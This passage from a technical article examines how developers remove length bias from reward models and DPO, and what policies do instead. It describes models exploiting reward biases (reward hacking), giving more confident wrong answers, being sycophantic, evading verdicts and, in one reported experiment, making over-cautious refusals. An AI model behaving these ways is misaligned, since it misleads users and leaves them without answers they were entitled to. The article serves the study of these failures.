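Users' behaviour could provide a measure that doesn't depend on a classifier recognising the verdict. Someone who receives B may well ask, "So which one is safer?" Since June 2026, Arena has ranked AI agents partly on such signals, including retries, expressions of disapproval and how models respond to corrections. Until September 2026, though, models earned credit on the corrections score for fixing a mistake after the user pointed it out, but not for getting it right the first time. Under a rule like that, a chatbot that wrote B and gave the verdict only when asked again would have earned credit that a chatbot that wrote A would not.

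## How can length be taken out of the reward?

To change how a model writes, developers have to take length out of the reward it trains on, because controlling for length in an evaluation doesn't affect the model's writing. They can subtract a length penalty from each score, build or edit a reward model so that its scores no longer follow length, or change the formula for direct preference optimisation. Each of these methods can put A, the short answer on nuclear power, ahead of B, the padded non-answer, but none of them helps put D, which gives the verdict, ahead of B, because D and B are the same length.

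### A fixed charge per token

The simplest correction is a *length penalty*:

corrected reward = reward − α × length

where α is the charge per token. The invented scores from the earlier example, which count words instead of tokens, show how large α has to be. With a bonus of 0.004 points per word, A scored 2.24 and B scored 2.40. B leads by 0.16 and is 290 words longer, so A overtakes it once the charge exceeds 0.16 / 290, or about 0.00055 points per word. That is only a seventh of the length bonus.

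| Charge per word | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 2.40 | 3.40 |
| 0.001 | 2.18 | 2.05 | 3.05 |
| 0.004 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.008 | 1.76 | −0.40 | 0.60 |

A penalty of 0.004 cancels the bonus exactly, so the reward depends only on the quality of each reply. A larger penalty ranks D below A, although the two are equally good. D leads B by 1.0 in every row.

Developers don't know how large the length bonus is in a real reward model. It depends partly on the model's scale, because a model whose scores are all twice as large needs twice the penalty. The bonus can also change during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN* that the relation between reward and length shifts as the policy starts to write different replies, and they settled for a constant tuned by hand.

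In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the same length penalty to 33 reward models, subtracting 0.001 points per character from their scores. Accuracy on RewardBench's fixed pairs improved noticeably. But the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21, and the penalty left some models biased towards shorter replies. For eight of the models, they also measured how much a chatbot's win rate varied when its instructions asked for concise or detailed replies. With the same penalty, this measure ranged from 12% for one reward model to 38% for another.

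### Separate scores for length and quality

Chen and colleagues' own method, ODIN, has the reward model learn the length bonus and then discards it. The model gets two output layers, or heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, the sum of the two scores has to predict which reply people preferred, as in an ordinary reward model. An additional penalty separates the heads:

|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

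This loss term is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score correlates perfectly with length. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so that they rely on different features. The length score can then capture the part of people's choices that length explains. Policy training uses only the quality score.

Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. On new pairs, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

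ODIN's accuracy on the test pairs suggests that it still favours longer replies. When people had preferred the shorter reply, the ordinary reward model also scored it higher 39.3% of the time and ODIN did so 45.4% of the time, both worse than guessing. People preferred the longer reply in 66% of the pairs, and ODIN's accuracy on those pairs was 82.4%. These figures imply that ODIN scored the longer reply higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The correlation between reward and length can still be near zero, probably because it covers replies to many different prompts, whereas each pair compares two replies to the same prompt.

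The researchers trained policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms and many settings, then plotted each policy's GPT-4 score against its average reply length. At lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained on ODIN's quality score scored higher than the best policies trained on the ordinary reward model, even though those policies had length penalties, capped rewards and more tuning. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies' replies to those of length-penalised policies with similar average lengths.

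In one published example, the prompt requests a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy rejects the claim and gives the right sum in 18 tokens. A policy trained with a length penalty does the same in 69 tokens, most of them pleasantries. Since both replies contain the verdict, the longer one is something like D and the shorter one something like A.

### Subtracting what length predicts

Huang and colleagues correct the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it. For each reply, they estimate the average score of replies of about the same length and subtract it:

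corrected reward = reward − average reward at that length

A refined version fits a smooth curve through the scores, giving most weight to replies of nearly the same length. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

Suppose the average quality of replies is 1.5 at both 60 words and 350 words. The length bonus raises the average scores to 1.74 and 2.90. Subtracting the average for its length from each reply's score leaves A with 0.50, B with −0.50 and D with 0.50, which is the right order.

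The method assumes that average quality doesn't depend on length. If 350-word replies were better, with an average quality of 2.0, their average score would be 3.40. Although D and A are equally good, D would then get 0 and A would still get 0.50, because the method counts any value that longer replies typically add as bias.

On RewardBench, the fitted curve reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Combined with the fixed length penalty, it raised accuracy by an average of 3.1 points across the 33 reward models. Huang and colleagues then used corrected scores to choose the best and worst of five replies to each of about 60,000 prompts, and trained policies on those pairs with DPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was about 9.5 points higher for Llama 3 8B and about 7 points higher for Gemma 2 9B than after training on uncorrected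 scores. The fixed penalty alone also worked well in this test.

### Learning the shape of the bias

A fixed penalty per word subtracts as much for the 300th word as for the 30th. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* uses a method called FiMi-RM to test whether the length bias in reward models is also constant per word. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model, with its length bias intact. They then train a small network to predict the reward model's score from the reply's length alone. Finally, they retrain the reward model to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps so that the small network can track whatever length bias remains.

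The learned curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases dips slightly. A and B lie on either side of this bend. Suppose the bonus is 0.004 points per word up to 75 words and zero after that. A then gets a bonus of 0.24 and B only 0.30, so A already leads without any correction. Subtracting 0.004 for every word would reduce D's score to 0.90 and A's to 2.00, penalising D for a bonus it never received.

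The researchers compared four reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B, all trained on 30,000 human comparisons of dialogues. The last three columns of the table describe replies on AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 judged against the starting model's replies.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer reply | Accuracy when they preferred the shorter | Length-controlled win rate, best of 8 | Length-controlled win rate, after DPO | Average tokens after DPO |
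|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed charge | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 62.2% | 174 |

The older methods had much less effect here than in their own tests. After DPO, the fixed penalty and ODIN each changed the win rate by less than one point. FiMi-RM did best in both settings, and again with Gemma 2 9B, although its margins there were smaller after DPO.

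People preferred the longer reply in 58% of the test pairs. Going by the accuracy figures, the ordinary reward model picked the longer reply about 65% of the time and FiMi-RM about 57%. FiMi-RM therefore removed the ordinary model's extra preference for length, but it still favoured longer replies about as often as people did.

### Editing the final layer

The newest of these methods, *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), corrects several biases at once. A reward model first turns a prompt and reply into a list of a few thousand numbers, h. Its final layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to produce the score. BiasReducer changes only these weights, w.

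It deals with seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each one, a small network learns a signal that tracks the attribute in h. It learns from naturally occurring differences between replies and, for every attribute except hedging, also from replies rewritten to have more or less of it. The researchers then calculate C, the direction in which h tends to move when that signal rises, and reduce the weights along it:

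new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With λ at 1, the new score has no linear correlation with the signal. For each attribute, the researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than two points. Before the reward model scores a new set of replies, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies up to four edits. This step doesn't require labels showing which replies are better.

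Liu and colleagues edited five reward models. Average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better reply has the plainer style, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. The largest gain, from 32.8% to 50.8%, was on 1,000 Arena votes in which people had rejected a reply that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. But a reward model that always picked the shorter reply would score 100% on the Arena test, so this test can't detect overcorrection. The two-point limit on ordinary pairs gives some protection against it.

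The researchers also trained two small policies by reinforcement learning, once with an original reward model and once with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the replies to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (untrained) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
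| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (untrained) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The edit prevented most of the increase in the length of Qwen's replies and made Llama's replies slightly shorter than before training, with no visible loss of quality. With only 100 prompts, the differences in sycophancy amount to a handful of replies.

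The edits for hedging and confidence are relevant to verdicts because reward models tend to prefer confident replies to hedged ones. Reducing that preference could help a reply that gives a verdict with honest doubts. It would barely change B's reward, because B hardly hedges. It might lower D's reward, if part of that reward came from D's assertive tone. Liu and colleagues also had the judge look for unsupported confidence, but their results don't include those figures.

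### Correcting direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, so the correction has to go into its formula. Park and colleagues started from the usual training objective and added a charge of α per token. The best policy then becomes

policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) × e^((r(x, y) − α × length) / β)

Solving this for r gives DPO's usual implicit reward plus α × length. In the comparison between a chosen and a rejected reply, the score difference therefore gains a term:

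difference in implicit reward + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected)

The added term attributes part of any preference for a longer reply to its length, so the policy learns less from that pair and more from one where the chosen reply is shorter. B is about 390 tokens longer than A, so with α at 0.01 the term has a magnitude of 3.9. At the start of training, when the implicit rewards are still zero, a vote for A has about 50 times as much influence on the policy as a vote for B. In ordinary DPO, the two votes would have equal influence.

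Park and colleagues sampled 256 replies from each trained policy and had GPT-4 compare them with the preferred replies in the data. With the length term, replies were much shorter and the win rates didn't change significantly. Raising β also shortens replies, but at the same average length, policies with the length term had win rates almost 20 points higher on dialogues and almost 15 points higher on Reddit summaries.

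Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the reward itself. Instead of summing over a reply's tokens, as ordinary DPO does, SimPO averages:

reward = (β / number of tokens) × log policy(y | x)

It uses no reference model and requires the chosen reply to outscore the rejected one by a fixed margin. The researchers compared it with ordinary DPO and with Park and colleagues' version. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. "Base" models had learned only from example conversations before this training, while "chat" models were the developers' finished products.

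| Starting model | Ordinary DPO | DPO with length term | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

The length term made little difference in this later test, while SimPO won in all four cases. Its success depended on dividing by length. Without that step, the two Mistral models scored only 11.9% and 19.1% and wrote long, repetitive replies.

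Yet SimPO's replies were about as long as DPO's. The chat version of Llama averaged 1,825 characters after SimPO and 1,837 after DPO. Meng and colleagues separately trained Gemma 2 9B with SimPO, and its average rose from 1,571 characters to 1,833. Averaging log probability over a reply's tokens doesn't remove any preference for longer replies that the training pairs contain.

### What the tests measured

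Researchers have tested some methods for correcting a reward model more rigorously than others. The table combines the original experiments with the later comparisons described above.

| Method | Fixed pairs | Best-of-N | Policy trained with DPO | Policy trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ODIN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average reward at each length | Yes | No | Yes | No |
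| FiMi-RM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| BiasReducer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Success on fixed pairs is the weakest evidence that a correction works. The DPO experiments are a moderate test, since the corrected reward model labels a fixed set of replies once. Reinforcement learning is the hardest test, because the policy keeps generating new replies. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference training, and none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

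No experiment measured whether replies gave a verdict, though two came close. The guidelines for ODIN's student raters included "Directness and Relevance", but defined this as avoiding tangents, and the students recorded only which reply was better overall. Claude's quality scale for BiasReducer put "evasive" replies at 3 or 4 out of 10, the same band as replies that were mostly filler, so a higher average score could mean less evasion, less filler or fewer mistakes. The other experiments reported accuracy, length, overall preference and scores on general benchmarks.

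### A against B, and D against B

As in an evaluation, removing the length bonus puts A ahead of B only if A's content scores higher. Suppose the reward model gives credit for coverage, which raises B's quality score from 1.0 to 2.2. B then still leads by 0.2 without the length bonus. Raising the per-word penalty from 0.004 to about 0.0047 would put A ahead, but it would penalise length itself, including useful length in other replies. Retraining the reward model against vagueness, or penalising unnecessary sentences as FORK does, addresses the remaining problem more directly.

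Between D and B, the correction cancels, just as it does in an evaluation. If f(length) is the amount that a correction subtracts, then

(r(D) − f(350)) − (r(B) − f(350)) = r(D) − r(B)

This holds for any f, including the fixed penalty and Huang and colleagues' curve. The ratio between the two replies' probabilities under the best policy depends on the same difference, so it doesn't change either. In Park and colleagues' formula, the length term for this pair is zero. SimPO divides both log-probabilities by the same number, so the higher one stays higher.

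ODIN and FiMi-RM retrain the reward model, and BiasReducer edits it, so any of them could change D's lead over B as a side effect. But their length corrections depend only on how scores vary with length, and B and D are the same length. In ODIN and FiMi-RM, the model can learn that D is better only from the human preferences in its training data.

BiasReducer could in principle also increase the reward for giving a verdict. A developer would need to find a signal for that attribute and set λ to a negative value, which would make the score depend more on it. Liu and colleagues tried only positive values, and giving a verdict wasn't among their seven attributes.

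If the reward model gives no credit for a verdict, then even with a perfect length correction, A scores the same as a 60-word reply that makes the same points but ends with "it depends on many factors".

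## What do models do instead when length is penalised?

A length penalty takes points off long replies but leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. If the reward model also favours confident wording, the model being trained can still raise its score by sounding more certain. Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases where developers remove one bias from the reward and the model learns to exploit another that is correlated with it. In their main experiment, a length penalty made replies shorter, but the model also gave more wrong answers and stated them with more confidence.

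### Shorter, surer and more often wrong

The researchers used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, minus 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They trained four copies at each penalty level, each with a different random seed.

They then gave each copy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, each copy wrote its own answer and stated the probability that it was correct. An AI judge checked these answers against the reference answers. The last row of the table shows how often a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

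| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Free-form accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Higher confidence when correct | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Without a length penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had started, so the penalty caused the harm, rather than preference training in general. Under the heavier penalty, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 15 points while average confidence rose by 4, so the gap grew mainly because the model was wrong more often.

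Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging. The hedge "I am not sure of the exact figures, but" has nine words, so the heavier penalty would subtract at least 0.7 points for it, in addition to any reduction in the reward model's score. This could explain the lack of hedging, but not the drop in accuracy. Some of that drop might come from refusals, which the AI judge would presumably have marked as wrong. The researchers consider this unlikely, but they didn't count refusals.

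The lighter penalty brought replies back to about their starting length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence could be due to chance. The damage is clear only for the heavier penalty, which pushed replies well below that length. Even there, the accuracy of 0.41 has a wide 95% interval, from 0.29 to 0.52. Training also cut replies off at 256 tokens, which left little room for padding. A penalty might do less harm to a policy whose replies had doubled in length. The experiment shows that substitution can happen, but it covers too few cases to estimate how often, with one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

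The researchers also tested whether the penalty made models more sycophantic. They asked "Are you sure?" after correct answers and counted how often the model changed to a wrong one. The rate did not clearly change: it was 58% without a penalty and 60% with the heavier one. Other data suggest that a shift is possible. Eight models wrote 14,375 replies to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. In *PRISM-X*, however, longer replies were more sycophantic, so the direction of any shift probably depends on the kind of question.

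### Reward models that penalise length and doubt

The reward model in that experiment was one of five that *One Bias After Another* tested for several biases. For the length test, Llama 3.1 8B solved a set of school maths problems, writing a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) for each. Llama then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the result after a correction described below.

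| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that was much longer. The four newer models favour shorter solutions. AllenAI's model chose the correct solution 81% of the time when it was short and only 56% of the time when it was long. The researchers attribute this bias to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Some of the drop may be justified because expanded solutions have more room for mistakes, but the correction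 reversed most of it for three of the four newer models.

For the hedging test, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers to four sets of questions on maths, general knowledge and reasoning. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and by 27.1 for the model in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. When both answers were wrong, the reward models usually preferred the one without the hedge. A policy that can't produce the correct answer would therefore get a higher reward for guessing without a hedge than with one.

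The correction needs no retraining. Like BiasReducer, it works on h, the list of numbers from which a reward model computes its score. The researchers averaged h over hedged answers, subtracted the average over the same answers without the hedge, and rescaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that stands for hedging. They then removed the part of h that lies along it:

new h = h − (p · h) × p

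This has the same effect on the score as a BiasReducer edit along the same direction with λ = 1. The length direction comes from comparing long and short correct solutions. After the edit, the score no longer depends on that direction, so the same method can correct a preference for either long or short solutions.

Removing the hedging direction cut the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to almost zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, while removing the length direction instead lowered it to 69.3%. Sycophancy was harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right. Editing out agreement with the user also reduced agreement with users who were right. Correcting length and hedging this way therefore leaves a reward that still favours sycophancy.

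### Why tests on fixed replies miss the change

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on previously collected replies. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such test can show whether a correction removed a bias, shifted it or went too far, even if the true quality of every reply is known. This is because training also depends on the replies the starting model tends to write, which the test does not take into account.

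In a simplified version of their proof, a reward model's score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and the three are unrelated in the test replies. Removing length from the score looks like a success, because the score no longer depends on length and its correlation with quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

The table compares the results of training four starting models on the corrected score, with β at 1, and on the uncorrected score. The models differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their own replies.

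| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but more confident |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Length falls by one standard deviation in all four cases, and each test on the fixed replies gives the same result in every case. In the third case, the starting model's longer replies are less confident and slightly better. Making those replies rarer raises confidence and lowers quality, much as in the experiment with Llama.

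Tests that only count correct rankings also miss changes in scale. If a correction halves all the scores, the rankings stay the same, but training behaves as if β had doubled. In *One Bias After Another*, removing the hedging direction shrank one reward model's average gap between good and bad replies from 20.2 to 5.2, while its accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. Training with the edited reward model and the same β would change the policy much less, and a developer who looked only at accuracy wouldn't know why.

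Accuracy on fixed tests still indicates fairly well which reward model is better overall, though it is a poor guide to what a particular correction will do. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models and compared their accuracy with the results of using them. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO.

### A correction that worked on average but not within prompts

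In their own tests, Huang and colleagues improved both accuracy and length-controlled win rates by subtracting from each reply's score the average score of replies of similar length. Lamparth and colleagues retested this calibration on the five reward models above. A small Llama model wrote 64 replies to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, and each reward model selected the reply it scored highest, before and after calibration.

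When replies to all prompts were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same prompt, which are the ones the selection compares, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. In the table, a win rate above 50% means the corrected reward model selected better replies than the original. The last column shows results for the method from *One Bias After Another*, with a length direction based on AlpacaEval replies.

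| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, original | After Huang's calibration | Win rate, Huang's calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

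After the calibration, all four newer models favoured shorter replies to the same prompt, possibly because some prompts attract replies that are both longer and higher-scoring. The calibration would treat that difference between prompts as length bias and penalise long replies within every prompt. On maths problems, harder questions may have longer solutions and lower scores, so the same error would favour long solutions. Consistent with this, all five models favoured longer solutions after the calibration. The solutions that AllenAI's model selected were correct 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

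These results don't overturn Huang and colleagues' findings. The differences in win rate are small, and the re-test used one standard setting for all five reward models and involved no policy training. Three of the researchers also worked on *One Bias After Another*, so the method that usually did better is their own. The re-test shows that a near-zero overall correlation isn't enough, but nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected replies, so it can't show whether bias might have shifted to either of them.

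The same gap appears in the 30 works on correcting preference training that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, counting the two methods in the re-test. Another 12 report that the corrected policy's replies improved, but give too little detail about what else changed. The other 13 don't measure the quality of the policy's replies. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence.

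### When the user needs a long reply

Overcorrecting for length can do harm even if models don't replace it with something else. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right length depends on the prompt. Someone who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" probably wants a longer answer than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy.

The researchers trained reward models on WebGPT and sorted the preference pairs by the lengths of the two replies. In the pairs they call length-sensitive, people had preferred the longer reply. They then trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare each policy's replies with those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The last two columns give the percentages of wins and losses, leaving out ties.

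| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, other pairs | Wins–losses, length-sensitive | Wins–losses, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | – | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 20–56 | 30–34 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 26–40 | 30–22 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 40–30 | 34–26 |

ODIN and data balancing both reduced errors on the other pairs but more than doubled errors on the length-sensitive pairs. The policy trained with ODIN lost more often than it won when length mattered. Bu and colleagues' own *adaptive* model scores quality and length separately, like ODIN, but keeps the length score and learns to weight it according to the prompt.

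Sorting pairs by whether the longer or shorter reply won is a rough way to identify prompts that need long replies, since people sometimes choose the longer reply by accident. Even so, the policy results show that a uniform length penalty does harm. If a user asks for a full comparison of nuclear power and coal, the penalty could lead the model to omit the discussion of mining and waste that the user wanted.

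Controlling length doesn't always lower quality. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) used a method that rescales rewards within each group of replies. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic chat benchmark, from 77.2 to 92.8, while the average reply grew from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. With ordinary GRPO, the average reply grew to 2,343 tokens. This is good evidence that a policy can improve without getting longer, but an overall chat score doesn't measure whether the policy also became overconfident.

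### What could replace a padded non-answer

If a padded non-answer such as B is penalised, the policy could instead give a direct correct answer, a confident wrong one, a short evasion or an open refusal. Which of these earns the most reward depends partly on how likely the policy's verdict is to be right.

The earlier example used invented scores of 2.0 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and 1.8 for a padded non-answer. A 15-word evasion, "Both have risks, and which one is safer depends on how you look at it", scores 1.0 in this example because it covers less. The length penalty is 0.004 points per word.

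| Reply | Words | Average reward without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, right 95% of the time | 60 | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| Verdict, right 80% of the time | 60 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| Verdict, right 50% of the time | 60 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Padded non-answer | 350 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| Short evasion | 15 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Without the penalty, a verdict must be right at least 90% of the time to earn the highest reward. The penalty lowers that threshold to 59%, and below it the short evasion earns the most. The penalty therefore replaces some padded non-answers with verdicts and others with short evasions. If the policy gives a verdict that is right 80% of the time, most users get a better reply than B, but one in five gets a wrong answer. A hedge would warn users that the verdict might be wrong, but the penalty and the reward model may both discourage it.

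An open refusal is about as short as the evasion, so it would get the highest reward on hard questions if the reward model scored it slightly higher. Human raters penalise refusals heavily, which makes this less likely. But refusals did appear in an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues describe, in which Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO and the kind of length penalty Singhal and colleagues used. GPT-4's preference for the penalised policy's replies still fell late in training, and the examples included over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues didn't compare the refusal rate with an unpenalised policy's, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals, but it evidently didn't prevent them.

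### Measuring what changed

To tell these outcomes apart, a study has to measure length, correctness, confidence, refusals and whether the reply gives a verdict.

| Outcome | Length | Verdict | Correct | Confidence | Open refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct correct answer | Short | Yes | Yes | High | No |
| Confident wrong answer | Short | Yes | No | High | No |
| Short evasion | Short | No | – | – | No |
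| Open refusal | Short | No | – | – | Yes |
| Padded non-answer | Long | No | – | – | No |

A study that measured only length would count the first four rows as the same success, while one that measured only accuracy would group the last four as failures. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the heavily penalised model answered about 41 of every 100 TriviaQA questions correctly. The other 59 replies could all have been wrong answers, or they could have been 30 wrong answers and 29 refusals. Reporting the share of replies that give an answer separately from the accuracy of those answers would show how many were refusals.

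Researchers should compare policies trained with and without the penalty from the same starting model, using several random seeds. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with at least two different starting models, because the same correction can help one and harm another. They also recommend a judge whose criteria differ from the reward's, because one with the same criteria could repeat the reward's mistakes.

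The questions should include some that the policy often gets wrong, where it is most likely to guess or evade. They should also include some for which "the evidence does not decide" is the correct verdict, so that a policy can't do well by always picking a side. Comparing stated confidence with accuracy on both kinds would show whether the policy still expresses doubt when it should.
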